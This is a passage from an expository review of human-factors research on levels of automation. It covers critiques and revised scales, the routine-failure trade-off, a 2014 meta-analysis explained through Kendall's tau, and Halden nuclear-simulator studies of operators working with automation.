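But even as a list of options, a scale may leave out the ones that matter. While working on future nuclear plants, Jamieson and colleagues had to decide whether operators should deal with many automated agents separately or through a single coordinating agent, and whether one crew member should communicate with an agent privately or the whole crew should follow the exchange. They found no useful guidance on these questions in research on levels. Two control rooms could have the same level of automation and differ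 on both points. A supervisor in one might hear an agent's warning along with everyone else, while a supervisor in the other might learn of it only if a colleague told her.

They also warned against replacing levels with a new favourite concept, because focusing on trust or teamwork alone could narrow a designer's choices just as much.

### Repairs and extensions

Christopher Wickens, a co-author of the 2000 model, thought researchers could repair it. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), he proposed to address some of Kaber's concerns by both simplifying and elaborating the routine–failure trade-off model of degree of automation, which holds that more automation helps while it works and hurts more when it fails. According to Kaber, Wickens wanted these changes to account for discontinuities, where people's responses to rising automation jump when the model predicts a gradual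 change.

One pattern of results could call for both simplifying a model and elaborating it. Suppose operators recover from failures equally well whether a computer lists options, suggests one or waits for approval, but much worse when it acts unless they veto. Researchers could then merge the first three levels, but they would need to divide the veto level more finely, because recovery there might depend on how long operators had to veto and how often they had practised.

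Repairs of this kind are normal in science, and a jump in the data is not a good reason to abandon a model. But adding a new condition for every result that doesn't fit is risky. The repaired model would fit the old experiments whether or not it was true, so testing it would require predicting the results of new ones, preferably with professionals as participants.

Endsley, like Kaber, thought levels had some use, but she wanted a model that covered more of the design. She had published one, the human-autonomy system oversight model, in *From Here to Autonomy* in 2017. It brings together research on situation awareness, monitoring, trust and being out of the loop. The level of automation is one design choice in the model, alongside interface features, adaptive automation (which changes the division of work during the task) and granularity of control (how detailed the operator's instructions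 are).

Her model also includes the automation's reliability, which no scale of levels records. In *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley describes an "automation conundrum": as designers add automation and make it more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to notice critical information and to be able to take over. If two undersea vehicles both work at Level 6, but one makes a serious mistake every week and the other every two years, the second vehicle's operator will probably be less ready when it goes wrong. A designer who looked only at the level would expect the two operators to be equally prepared.

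A broad model like Endsley's is good protection against overlooking something important. But it is harder to test than a simple one, because a failed prediction could be due to the level of automation, the interface, the operator's trust or some combination.

### What one level hides

Kaber hoped to get better models by adding detail to levels. Christopher Miller thought researchers needed better models before they could draw up a good scale. In the abstract of his commentary, which ScienceGate's *continuous analog* reproduces, he argues that people and automation can relate to each other in a continuous range of ways, along several dimensions. Any scale divides this range into blocks and treats everything inside a block as the same. That can be productive if the lost detail was only a distraction, but Miller thought researchers did not yet know enough to say which details they could safely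 lose.

Miller argued that a single level can misrepresent a system even when it describes only one stage of one component. His example was an e-mail filter that deletes messages from known fraudsters without telling the user, moves doubtful ones to a junk folder for her to check, and marks a few others as important but leaves them in the inbox. The deletions belong near the top of the ten-level scale and the important marks near the bottom. The user can also change how the filter handles later messages by moving one out of the junk folder. Giving each stage its own level would not solve the problem, because the filter makes the same kind of decision about every message but treats the results differently.

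Miller had already proposed some of the missing dimensions in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (2005). The paper compared automation to a subordinate and used a business trip to illustrate three ways to give a subordinate more autonomy. Abstraction is how broad the task is. "Get me to Los Angeles on Monday" leaves more to decide than an order to book a particular kind of flight on a particular website. Authority is how far the subordinate can act without approval. Aggregation is how many resources it controls, such as whether it can spend $5,000 or has to ask about anything over $100.

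Suppose one booking program accepts a broad instruction but asks for approval of every ticket, and another needs detailed instructions but buys the tickets without asking. The first has more autonomy in abstraction and the second has more in authority. Neither has the higher level overall, because each is higher on one dimension, which is also why some pairs of four-stage designs cannot be ranked. A researcher who gave both programs the same middling score might blame inconsistent data when users responded to them differently, although the scale had grouped together two different kinds of design.

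In defence of Kaber, experimenters can only build and compare a few designs from a continuum, and they need some way of choosing them. They could at least partly meet Miller's objection by describing each design on all three dimensions and reporting the results for each dimension separately.

According to Kaber, Neelam Naikar objected that levels describe who does what in a system but leave out who can do what. She uses cognitive work analysis, which maps the constraints on a job and leaves workers free to decide how to do it within them. From this she developed a diagram of work organisation possibilities, which shows the functions that each person or machine could perform and where their abilities overlap.

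For example, a small ferry has a captain, a mate and an autopilot. Any of the three can steer, and the captain or the mate can watch the radar, which gives six combinations. If nobody can safely do both jobs at once in fog, the two combinations that give one person both jobs are ruled out, leaving four. A level of automation describes the combination in use on a normal day, probably with the autopilot steering and the mate at the radar. If the autopilot fails, the crew needs to know the other combinations. A designer who has seen only the normal one might put the radar screen out of the captain's reach without noticing that this removes two of the four combinations.

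Researchers who use levels can reply that adaptive automation already allows the level to change during a task. That covers changes the designers planned, but Naikar wanted designers to leave room for changes the crew works out for itself. However, her diagram cannot show which of the possible arrangements a crew will choose or how well the crew will perform in it, and Kaber wanted to record both.

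### Whether function allocation can be a science

Thomas Sheridan was sceptical about the whole project. In the passage EE World quotes, he said that a science of function allocation for system design "may be an unachievable objective", and that the design of large systems would remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. Canellas and Haga report that he also named the version of the driving scale adopted by the US road safety regulator as an example of levels that do not suit their context.

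If Sheridan is right, Kaber's descriptive scales will never be complete enough to design from. But the same doubt applies to the critics' methods, since coactive design and work analysis are also meant to make design more systematic. Jamieson and Skraaning were more hopeful than Sheridan about learning general principles from experiments, if the experiments are realistic. Evan Byrne, another respondent, thought that a better understanding of how people behave with automation would strengthen the models and help designers. Sheridan was writing about the overall design of large systems, so his view is compatible with useful findings about smaller matters, such as how long a driver needs to take control.

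The remaining replies mostly proposed ideas for designers to consider alongside levels or in place of them. John Lee thought looking at a system from several perspectives might achieve more than refining the question of "who does what". He proposed network analysis, which treats automation as part of a network whose members depend on each other and compete for resources. For instance, two automated cars heading for the same gap in traffic affect each other's safety, and their levels don't affect which car gets the gap.

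Mary Cummings thought levels were of no use in design beyond classification. She started from an older distinction between skills, which people perform almost automatically; rules, which they apply to familiar situations; and knowledge, which they need to reason about unfamiliar ones. She added expertise and uncertainty, so a designer would ask how much uncertainty a task involves, what kind of expertise it needs, and whether the machine has that expertise. Keeping a car in a well-marked lane is largely a skill, but working out what a police officer means by waving at an empty junction requires knowledge. Cummings warned that cars that could not cope with such uncertainty would be only partly capable and potentially very dangerous.

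Alex Kirlik thought designers should pay more attention to how people adapt. People using automation often satisfice, meaning they settle for a good enough option without looking for the best one. An operator who has approved two hundred sound plans may start to check only the part where she once found a mistake. This departs from the procedure, but it may be a sensible use of her time, and a designer who knew about it could put that part of the plan at the top of the screen.

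Catherine Burns agreed with Kaber's article and worried that human factors research was falling behind the technology. In *Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up* (2018), she asked for richer models, field studies and more complex laboratory studies, and saw an opportunity in the massive amounts of data that researchers can now collect. This could weaken Price's prediction that the necessary data would never exist. Cars can record steering and braking on millions of ordinary trips, which no laboratory could reproduce. But such records would fill only the performance row of the Level 3 entry, because they would show when a driver braked but very little about what she understood.

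### Kaber's scheme of 2019

Kaber answered the commentaries in the same volume with "Reflections on Commentaries on 'Issues in Human–Automation Interaction Modeling'" (listed in Exaly's *David B Kaber*). In March 2019 he presented a way to combine the proposals, treating most of them as design methods and assigning each to a stage in a system's life cycle. He reasoned that several need similar inputs and that the output of one may be useful to the next.

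| Phase | Methods | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Original levels; Burns's mix of work analysis and degree of automation; Cummings's expertise model; Endsley's oversight model; Wickens's degree of automation | Find feasible allocations and decide what to automate |
| Detailed design | Descriptive levels; Cummings's model again; coactive design; Lee's networks; Wickens's degree of automation again | Project the outcomes and plan for failures |
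| Development and testing | Coactive design with interdependence analysis; Lee's networks; Miller's shared mental models; Naikar's diagrams | Adjust the design using prototypes |
| Operation | Miller's shared mental models; Kirlik's adaptive behaviour; descriptive levels with new data | Compare predictions with actual use |
| Disposal or redesign | Coactive design; Lee's networks | Use operating records to improve the next version |

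Kaber limited the original levels here to the concept phase, after which designers use the descriptive version or another method. Jamieson and Skraaning had made a similar point as a criticism, saying that the idea of levels may not survive beyond the conceptual phase. Kaber and his severest critics could agree on when a design team should stop using the original scales, while still disagreeing about whether it should use them at all.

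The order of the methods still favours levels, because a team that follows the scheme allocates functions first and turns to coactive design only in the next phase. Dekker and Woods would say that this is too late. The team designing the walking robot could still add editable footsteps at that point, but it might already have ordered a planner that produces only complete sequences. Nobody can tell from the scheme how often this would happen. Kaber noted that some of the methods were still under development, and he recommended the sequence without results from a project that had followed it.

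He also described a problem for his descriptive levels. He sorted road hazards by how complex a response they require. Early automation handles the simple, frequent hazards and must hand the middling ones over to the driver, while neither can manage the most complex. As drivers rely on automation for the easy cases, they lose practice and may get worse at the middling ones. Kaber's paradox arises when drivers lose this skill faster than engineers can extend the automation to the same hazards. In the Level 3 example, the four-second takeover time might come from drivers who had spent twenty years driving by hand. Drivers who had grown up with automated cars might need six seconds, so researchers would have to keep repeating the measurements.

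### Scales proposed since 2018

Researchers have continued to produce new scales. *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework*, by Ruscio, Metge and colleagues at Airbus (2024), acknowledges Jamieson and Skraaning's argument but replies that engineers still need to know what the person and the machine are each doing and how they depend on each other. This is a good reason to describe the division of work, but it doesn't answer the criticism that levels predict operators' behaviour badly.

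Their framework keeps the four stages of the 2000 model and gives each stage six levels, from 0 for no support to 5 for full automation. Each level number has the same general meaning at every stage, and a decision tree helps the analyst choose the level. The definitions include some of the operator's duties, which were dropped from the short list of ten levels. At Level 2 of action, the system carries out a full sequence and the operator must be ready to step in immediately. At Level 3, she must step in within a reasonable time when the system prompts her.

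Ruscio and colleagues apply it to an arrival manager, a tool that works out the order in which aircraft should land. They suggest levels for ordinary conditions and for traffic so heavy that it might overload the controller:

| Stage | Ordinary traffic | Heavier traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | 3: system gathers data by criteria the controller can change | 3: unchanged |
| Analyse it | 5: system calculates the landing sequence | 5: unchanged |
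| Decide | 2: system proposes a delay and the controller approves it | 3: system's choice stands unless the controller vetoes it |
| Act | 0: controller instructs the crew | 4: system sends the arrival time while the controller monitors |

The table shows where the change takes place. In ordinary traffic, the controller approves a two-minute delay and tells the crew how to lose the time. In heavier traffic, she has to catch a bad instruction before the system sends it, when she has the most aircraft to watch. Kaber would have called the definition of Level 3 for decisions presumptive, because it specifies "adequate time to veto" without a measurement of how long that is for a busy controller.

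Measuring it for the whole framework would be a huge task, because six levels at each of four stages allow 1,296 combinations. If the effects of the stages added up, researchers could study the 24 separate levels and calculate the effects of the combinations. If automation at one stage changes how people respond to automation at another, researchers would have to study many of the combinations directly. Ruscio and colleagues said that validation was still under way and that one of its aims was to make better predictions from empirical data.

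A more recent proposal, *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), uses levels mainly to give designers, engineers, commanders and policy-makers a shared language. The team, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, took an eight-level scale from NASA and named each level, such as "task delegation" for Level 4 and "goal delegation" for Level 6. They also marked whether the person is in the loop (actively involved), on the loop (able to intervene) or out of it.

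They tried it on a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. Two experts in naval operations used one interface built for Level 4 and another built for Level 6, in a scenario that went from low urgency to an acute threat. Neither level was clearly better throughout. The team then designed an interface that mixed the two, with more automation for gathering and interpreting information and more human control over decisions and dangerous actions. Two more experts evaluated it, and the team concluded that the right level depends on the step and the situation. This conclusion agrees with what the Defense Science Board said in 2012 about missions, but it rests on the opinions of four people, and the team reported no measurements of workload or situation awareness.

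The names also raise an old difficulty. Van Tuijn and colleagues class Level 4 as "in the loop" and call its use for dangerous actions "human-approved execution". But the boat carries out its own proposal if the countdown ends without a response, so silence counts as approval, as it does at Level 6 of the 1978 scale.

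## Laboratory experiments on the effects of higher automation

Kaber acknowledged conflicting experiments, and the most informative of them follow a similar plan. Volunteers, usually students, learn a computer task and do it with varying amounts of help from an automated system. The experimenters record how well the volunteers do while the automation works, then make it fail and record how well they do by hand. Some also freeze the screen at random moments and ask the volunteers what is going on, which measures situation awareness directly.

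### Five levels of help with navigation

Endsley and Kiris published an early experiment of this kind in 1995. Students made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to recommend or make a choice. Automation ranged over five levels, from students deciding alone to the system deciding and acting without them. Then the expert system failed, and the students had to make the decisions themselves.

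Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Gawron reports that the percentage of correct responses was highest under manual control and lowest under full automation. Endsley and Kiris mainly blamed a shift from active to passive processing of information. A student who had watched the system choose might know which route it picked but not why others were rejected, as she would if she had compared them herself.

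The experiment supports the basic idea behind levels, because the amount of control people kept affected how much they knew later. Endsley and Kiris saw intermediate levels as a way to limit this loss of knowledge. But people in the manual condition scored highest on correct responses, so an intermediate level was a compromise between getting help and staying prepared.

### Ten levels and a screen full of targets

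Four years later, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* tested ten levels, each a different way of sharing the four functions in Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, had already described what appears to be the same experiment. The person alone monitors the display at Level 1, the computer alone does so at Level 10, and they share the monitoring at every level in between. The other three functions change as follows:

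| Level | Generates options | Selects one | Implements it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |
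| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Thirty university students watched boxes of different colours and sizes move towards the centre of a screen. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes in time and incurred penalties for the ones that reached the centre. They could never eliminate all the boxes, so they needed a strategy. The students did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times, for a minute each time, and the students had to work by hand. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times to ask questions.

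That is not much data for comparing ten levels. If the experimenters divided the trials equally, each level had twelve trials, only six of which included failures. The data on recovery at each level would cover eighteen minutes of manual work.

The best level of automation depended on the measure of performance. Students handled the most boxes at Levels 2 and 3, where they chose the targets and the computer helped to eliminate them, but they missed the fewest at Levels 7 and 8, where the computer generated some or all of the options.

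Students recovered worst from failures at Levels 3 and 8, which both let them queue boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley thought that these students were concentrating on upcoming boxes and so ignored what was happening at the time, including the failure. Level 3 illustrates the routine–failure trade-off, since it was among the best levels while the automation worked and among the worst when it stopped. But Level 2 also improved routine performance, and students recovered better at levels that kept them involved in eliminating the boxes. In this task, a designer could have gained much of the improvement in routine performance while avoiding the worst recoveries from failure.

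The two experiments' results differ most clearly on situation awareness. In the 1995 experiment, participants had less awareness at higher levels of automation. In the target task, students understood the state of the system better at Levels 6, 8, 9 and 10 (full automation) than under manual control or at the other levels. Kaber and Endsley attributed this to the computer selecting targets for the students at these levels, which gave them more time to look at the screen.

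Both results could be right. A student who hands over a navigation decision may lose her main reason for thinking about the routes, whereas handing over one of several urgent jobs may give a student time to see what is on the screen. The experiments differed in their tasks, levels of automation and measures, so they cannot show whether this explains the different results.

They also have different implications for intermediate levels. The 1995 results suggest that an operator who keeps some control will be better prepared than one who keeps none. In the target task, recovery was worst at Levels 3 and 8, which are both intermediate, and students handled fewer boxes when they and the computer shared the job of generating options. Kaber and Endsley still presented their findings as support for intermediate levels. But eight of their ten levels lie between the two extremes, so the best result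 was likely to come from one of those eight anyway.

### How the 2014 meta-analysis ranked its experiments

By the early 2010s, researchers had tested the idea on several other tasks. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) called the results "somewhat mixed" in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*.

In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey tested the routine–failure trade-off with a meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 18 experiments. Researchers also call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. Jamieson and Skraaning later used the same 18 experiments as a proxy for the evidence on levels of automation in general.

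Onnasch and colleagues searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards, and asked other researchers for reports that were hard to find. They included an experiment if it compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure. The 18 experiments covered tasks as different as controlling a process, directing air traffic and routing unmanned aircraft.

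They then ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation. Working by hand had rank 0, the least automated system had rank 1, and so on. For example, a medical system that recommends a treatment would rank above one that only diagnoses the patient, and a system that also gives the treatment would rank higher still.

Some pairs of designs cannot be ranked by degree of automation, but Onnasch and colleagues said that none of their experiments contained such a pair. The ten levels in the target task contain three. The computer does more of the implementation at Level 3 than at Level 4, but at Level 4 it also helps generate options. Levels 6 and 7 conflict in a similar way, as do Levels 7 and 8. These three pairs out of 45 would make little difference to the result.

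The meta-analysis grouped the experiments' results into six measures: performance on the main task while the automation worked and after it failed, performance on a second task in both conditions, self-reported workload, and situation awareness. The situation awareness measure covered quite different kinds of results, including answers to questions asked while the simulation was frozen and errors such as following wrong advice from the automation. An operator who makes that error may have misunderstood the situation, or may have understood it well but trusted the computer more than herself.

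### What Kendall's tau measures

For each experiment, Onnasch and colleagues used Kendall's tau to see whether a higher rank of automation went with a better or worse result. Tau compares two rankings by looking at every pair of conditions. It is +1 if more automation always went with a higher result and −1 if it always went with a lower one.

Suppose an experiment compares three systems, A, B and C, from least to most automated. People perform significantly better with C than with A or B, but the difference between A and B is not statistically significant. Of the three pairs of systems, the more automated one does better in two, and the third is a tie.

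Tau is the number of pairs in the expected order minus the number in the reverse order, divided by the square root of the product of two counts, the pairs that differ in automation and the pairs that differ in outcome. Here, two pairs are in the expected order and none are in the reverse order. All three pairs differ in automation and two differ in outcome, so tau is (2 − 0)/√(3 × 2), or 0.816. If C had been significantly worse than the other two, tau would be −0.816.

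The calculation does not use the size of the difference. If people took 60 seconds to find a fault using systems A and B and 58 seconds using C, tau would be 0.816, provided the experiment was large enough for that difference to be significant. If they took 5 seconds using C, tau would still be 0.816, although C would be far more useful.

Tau also depends on the number of participants. If the same experiment had more participants and found that B was slightly but significantly better than A, all three pairs would be in order and tau would rise to 3/√(3 × 3), or 1. If it had fewer participants and found no significant differences, the meta-analysis would record 0. So a zero might mean that automation made no difference, or that the experiment was too small to detect one.

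For Endsley and Kiris's five levels, tau was −0.837, both for performance after the failure and for situation awareness. The formula gives this value when seven of the ten pairs of levels are in reverse order and three are tied: −7/√(10 × 7). Three tied pairs mean that three of the five levels tied with one another. If these were the three intermediate levels, which would fit Gawron's account of manual control as best and full automation as worst, the results give no reason to prefer one intermediate level to another.

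Onnasch and colleagues discarded so much information because the original articles rarely reported effect sizes, and a conventional meta-analysis would have had to leave out many of those articles. They acknowledged that their coding was coarse and might have hidden trends within an experiment.

### What the 18 experiments showed

Onnasch and colleagues averaged the values of tau for each measure, giving each experiment equal weight:

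| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Results as automation increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 | 12 better, 3 unrelated, 1 worse |
| Main task, after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 3 with almost no relation, 1 better |
| Second task, automation working | 8 | +0.29 | 3 better, 5 unrelated |
| Second task, after a breakdown | 3 | 0 | 3 unrelated |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 unrelated, 2 higher |
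| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 worse, 4 unrelated, 2 better |

The first two rows give the evidence for the trade-off. The benefit to routine performance is the stronger of the two effects and the less surprising, since automated aids are usually built to make ordinary work easier. The evidence that higher automation worsens performance after a breakdown comes from only nine experiments, four of which did not show this effect. Onnasch and colleagues nevertheless thought that their results confirmed the lumberjack effect fairly conclusively, although they were more cautious about situation awareness.

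The workload result falls short of statistical significance, because the test statistic of −1.28 does not reach the critical value of −1.36 given in the same table. One of the values used to calculate it also seems to be wrong. The meta-analysis gives the 1999 target experiment a tau of +0.80, meaning that workload rose with automation, but *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports lower workload when the computer selected the options, which it did at the top three levels. If the sign is wrong, correcting it changes the average to −0.38, which passes the test, so the claim that automation reduces workload may be better supported than the published figure suggests.

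Onnasch and colleagues also found that the trade-off was stronger when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They reasoned that people who choose actions themselves understand the situation better and can take over more easily.

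Because each increase in automation seemed to bring some additional risk, they rejected the general advice that medium automation is best. They instead recommended keeping operators involved in deciding and acting wherever a failed takeover would have serious consequences. For example, a hospital could automate the collection and analysis of a patient's test results but leave the choice of treatment to the doctor.

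But only two of the six experiments measured the main task after a breakdown. Their values were −0.82 and −1, and the figure of −0.90 is their average. Manzey and Onnasch worked on both experiments and on the meta-analysis. Their findings may well be correct, and the explanation is sensible, but two experiments from one research group are little evidence for a boundary that designers in every field are supposed to respect.

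### The four experiments without students

Jamieson and Skraaning asked whether the findings apply to complex work settings. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning extracted the other four, and the values they give match those in the original:

| Experiment | Participants and setting | Routine performance | After a breakdown | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
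| Calhoun and colleagues, 2009 | Military personnel, not experts in the task; commercial simulator | −0.82 | Not measured | 0 |
| Cummings and Mitchell, 2007 | Active-duty military personnel; laboratory simulation of a future task | 0 | Not measured | 0 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005 | Air traffic controllers; medium-fidelity simulator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sarter and Schroeder, 2001 | Airline pilots; full-scope simulator | +1 | Not measured | Not measured |

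Calhoun and colleagues also recorded a zero for the second task, and Metzger and Parasuraman recorded zeros for the second task in both conditions and for workload. Ten of the twelve values from these four experiments are therefore zero. The other two show one benefit of automation, to routine performance, and one harm.

Jamieson and Skraaning base their doubts about predictions in complex work mainly on these zeros. They added a fifth experiment of their own, with licensed nuclear operators, which also did not show the expected pattern. They complained that the meta-analysis did not warn readers against applying its predictions to complex settings.

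They also suggested that the pattern would look stronger without the four experiments, and in the published values it does. The average tau for routine performance is +0.66 in the twelve student experiments that measured it and +0.05 in the four others, so the combined figure describes neither group well, at least on this measure.

Onnasch and colleagues reported that expertise did not affect the trade-off, but they could hardly have detected an effect. In their data, only Metzger and Parasuraman measured performance on the main task after a breakdown with participants who were not students, so the evidence about professionals for that half of the trade-off came from a single experiment.

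The same lack of data limits Jamieson and Skraaning's argument. Six of the ten zeros come from that one experiment, and a zero may only mean that there were too few participants to detect a difference. Professionals are harder to recruit than students, which makes small experiments more likely. The four experiments show that researchers had barely tested the trade-off on controllers and pilots, not that it doesn't affect them. With so little testing, designers can't safely rely on the predictions in a cockpit or a control room.

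Professionals may monitor automation better than students in some ways and worse in others. A controller with fifteen years' experience may understand at a glance a traffic pattern that a student would have to work out. But she may also have seen the automation work correctly thousands of times, which could make her check it less often than a student who first used it that morning. Experiments with students cannot show which effect is larger.

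Some research on pilots outside the 18 experiments suggests that automation erodes some skills more than others. Gawron describes a study by Casner and colleagues, who varied the level of automation for 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had kept their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, but their thinking skills had suffered more, and they were worse at navigating and recognising failures without the automation. These pilots had used automation for years, while the students in the target task had used theirs for a few minutes. Both groups might struggle when the computer stops, but the pilots would need practice, while the students would need a better view of what the computer had been doing.

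In another study of 18 airline pilots, Casner and Schooler found that thoughts unrelated to the task made up 21 per cent of the pilots' reports when a flight went as planned and 7 per cent when it did not. This fits the idea that uneventful work lets attention drift. An average over the whole flight would hide the pilots' greater attention when something unusual happened. The study compared uneventful flights with eventful ones, so it does not show how much of the drifting was due to a higher level of automation.

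### Using the trade-off in design

The meta-analysis supports the modest claim that, in laboratory tasks students can learn quickly, more automation usually improves routine performance and often worsens recovery from failures. This is a good reason to test any new system with the automation switched off. It is much less help in deciding how far to automate, because a designer would also need to know how much automation improves routine performance, how much it worsens recovery, and how often failures happen.

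Suppose a control room can choose between a system that recommends responses to alarms and one that carries them out. The second saves five seconds on each of 10,000 routine alarms a year, or about 14 hours in total. Once a year it fails, and the operator takes two minutes longer to recover than she would have with the first system. The second system is clearly better if those two minutes only delay a shipment, but not if they allow a tank to overflow with acid. Tau would be the same in both cases, and also if the delay were two seconds instead of two minutes.

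Later researchers have sometimes cited the meta-analysis with more confidence than its data justify. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, writes that earlier research shows "clear trade-offs", in which more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload but degrades situation awareness and recovery from failure. This fairly summarizes the direction of the average effects, but it leaves out that situation awareness did not get worse in six experiments and that nearly all the evidence on recovery came from students. These omissions matter because Johnson was writing about industrial work.

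Johnson, who mainly studied adaptive automation, combined 35 studies of it published between 2000 and 2025 and, unlike Onnasch and colleagues, calculated effect sizes. She used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Adaptive automation improved task performance, with a g of about 0.35 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.60). If people's times on a task typically varied by 20 seconds, an effect of this size would make them about 7 seconds faster on average.

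Johnson found an improvement of about 0.30 in safety, which included situation awareness and recovery from failures. She took this as a sign that adaptive automation can reduce the harm that a fixed, high level of automation does when it fails. That would help a designer who wants the benefits of automation in routine operation but worries about people having to take over when it fails. But her comparison conditions included both fixed automation and manual work, and she combined them in a single figure. Some of the improvement may come from people who did better with adaptive help than with no help at all, which would not be evidence about the harm from a high fixed level.

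## Simulator studies with nuclear plant operators

Experiments with students did not establish whether more automation affects trained professionals in the same way. The nuclear industry is well placed to test this because it has full-scope simulators, in which a complete control room runs on a computer model of the plant and operators can deal with a serious fault without endangering anybody. The OECD Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway, carried out about a dozen projects on automation between 1997 and 2017, most of them in its own laboratories.

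In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning re-analysed the four of these studies that dealt with levels of automation, all of them led by other researchers. They checked the earlier statistics, looked for new findings and compared results across the studies. They came to doubt that anyone can reliably assign a level of automation to realistic work. They also came to doubt that a high level harms professional operators in the way the routine–failure trade-off predicts.

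### Assigning a level to a realistic scenario

The 1998 study was based on the view that, in a real plant, the level of automation depends on the task. A protection system may shut a reactor down within seconds, while a small leak may leave the crew to do most of the work by hand. Forcing both events to the same level of automation would be artificial. The researchers therefore looked for whole scenarios in which the level was naturally high or low, rather than varying it within one task as laboratory experiments do. They wanted scenarios of both high and low complexity at each level, and adjusted the ones they found to fit. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer developed and classified six scenarios.

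This kept the scenarios realistic but made the results hard to interpret. If crews did worse in a highly automated shutdown than in a leak they handled mostly manually, the cause could be the automation or the event. The researchers deliberately accepted this problem, and the re-analysis gave ambiguous results.

Jamieson and Skraaning then tried to check the experts' classifications against technical records of each scenario. The records covered several kinds of automatic device, including controllers, which regulate variables such as temperature and pressure; protections, which keep safety-critical values within limits; and programs, which switch groups of components on or off in sequence. For each kind, the records included how many devices were involved and how long they were active. They also included how often, and for how long, operators did automated tasks by hand.

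They combined these figures into several indexes of automation. One took the number of automatic activities and subtracted the number of manual replacements. Another did the same with the time spent on each. Two invented scenarios show how such indexes can disagree:

| | Automatic activity | Manual replacement | Index by number | Index by minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 20 times, 10 minutes in all | 5 times, 30 minutes in all | 15 | −20 |
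| Scenario B | 8 times, 50 minutes in all | 4 times, 5 minutes in all | 4 | 45 |

Scenario A is more automated when measured by number, and Scenario B when measured by minutes. Jamieson and Skraaning had the same difficulty with the six real scenarios. None of their calculations matched the experts' original assessment, and they could justify almost any classification by choosing a suitable index. They offered what they called a pessimistic interpretation, that a level of automation might be an abstraction with no basis in reality.

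That goes further than the evidence. Counting device activity is a doubtful way to measure a level of automation, which mainly describes who decides and who may intervene. A controller that adjusts a valve 400 times an hour has no more authority than one that adjusts it twice. The experts may have judged authority sensibly, and the indexes may not have measured it. It would have been simpler to have a second team classify the same scenarios independently. If the teams had agreed, the classifications would have been meaningful even without a formula to reproduce them.

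The result still poses a problem for applying levels of automation to a whole plant. The plant's records were not enough to determine which scenarios were highly automated, so a designer who disagreed with the three experts would have had no obvious way to show they were wrong.

### Searching for operators who were out of the loop

In the 2009 study, automation controlled nearly everything. It took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50 per cent of reactor power and did basic monitoring for deviations. The operators supported it when something in the plant failed. They had never worked with automation that actively controlled a whole plant, so if a high level of automation puts people out of the loop, the effect should have appeared here.

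The main experiment compared other factors, including how much of its workings the automation displayed, how crews staffed several reactor units, and how overview displays were designed. Jamieson and Skraaning searched its data for moments when operators had lost track of the process. They first looked for unusually poor situation awareness or task performance scores. They also had video, simulator logs, crew interviews, and the judgments of a process expert, who watched each run and pressed one button when the crew seemed to fall out of the loop and another when it recovered.

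Experts then classed 17 of the candidate cases as probable out-of-the-loop events and 127 as in the loop. In a further review, experts examined the 17 in detail. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the loss of performance they had expected under high automation was absent.

The search was careful, and it is reassuring that so much automation did not produce obvious confusion. But the study had no comparison with a lower level of automation, so even if all 17 events had been genuine, nobody could have said whether manual control would have produced fewer.

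The search also relied on experts recognising the problem from operators' outward behaviour, but an operator who has lost track of an automated start-up may look calm as long as it goes well. The automation was new to these crews, so they may have watched it more closely than they would after two years of successful start-ups. The study is therefore better evidence about a crew's first encounter with such a system than about daily use.

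### Automated procedures in a French simulator

The other two studies varied the automation deliberately by giving operators different versions of a computerised procedure system. Nuclear crews do much of their work from written procedures, and researchers at Halden had been developing software to handle them since 1985, according to *Computerized operating procedures*.

Suppose a step in a procedure is to close a relief valve and confirm that the pressure has stopped falling. The software could show the step on a screen. It could also show the current pressure beside it, which automates the gathering of information. A more automated version could check whether the pressure had stopped falling, and a still more automated one could close the valve itself. Jamieson and Skraaning used the four-stage model of 2000 and an engineering standard for such systems to describe how much each version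 automated.

The first experiment took place in the early 2000s, in a simulator belonging to the French electricity company EDF. More automated procedures made routine work more efficient, but had no detectable effect on workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure.

The result for routine work was F(2,10) = 6.80, with a p-value of about 0.014. F compares the differences between conditions with the remaining variation, and the p-value is the chance of a result at least this large if the conditions had no effect. The numbers in brackets mean that the experiment had six participants if everyone used all three versions of the procedures, or thirteen if each person used only one. An experiment that small can detect a large effect on routine work but easily miss a moderate one on anything else.

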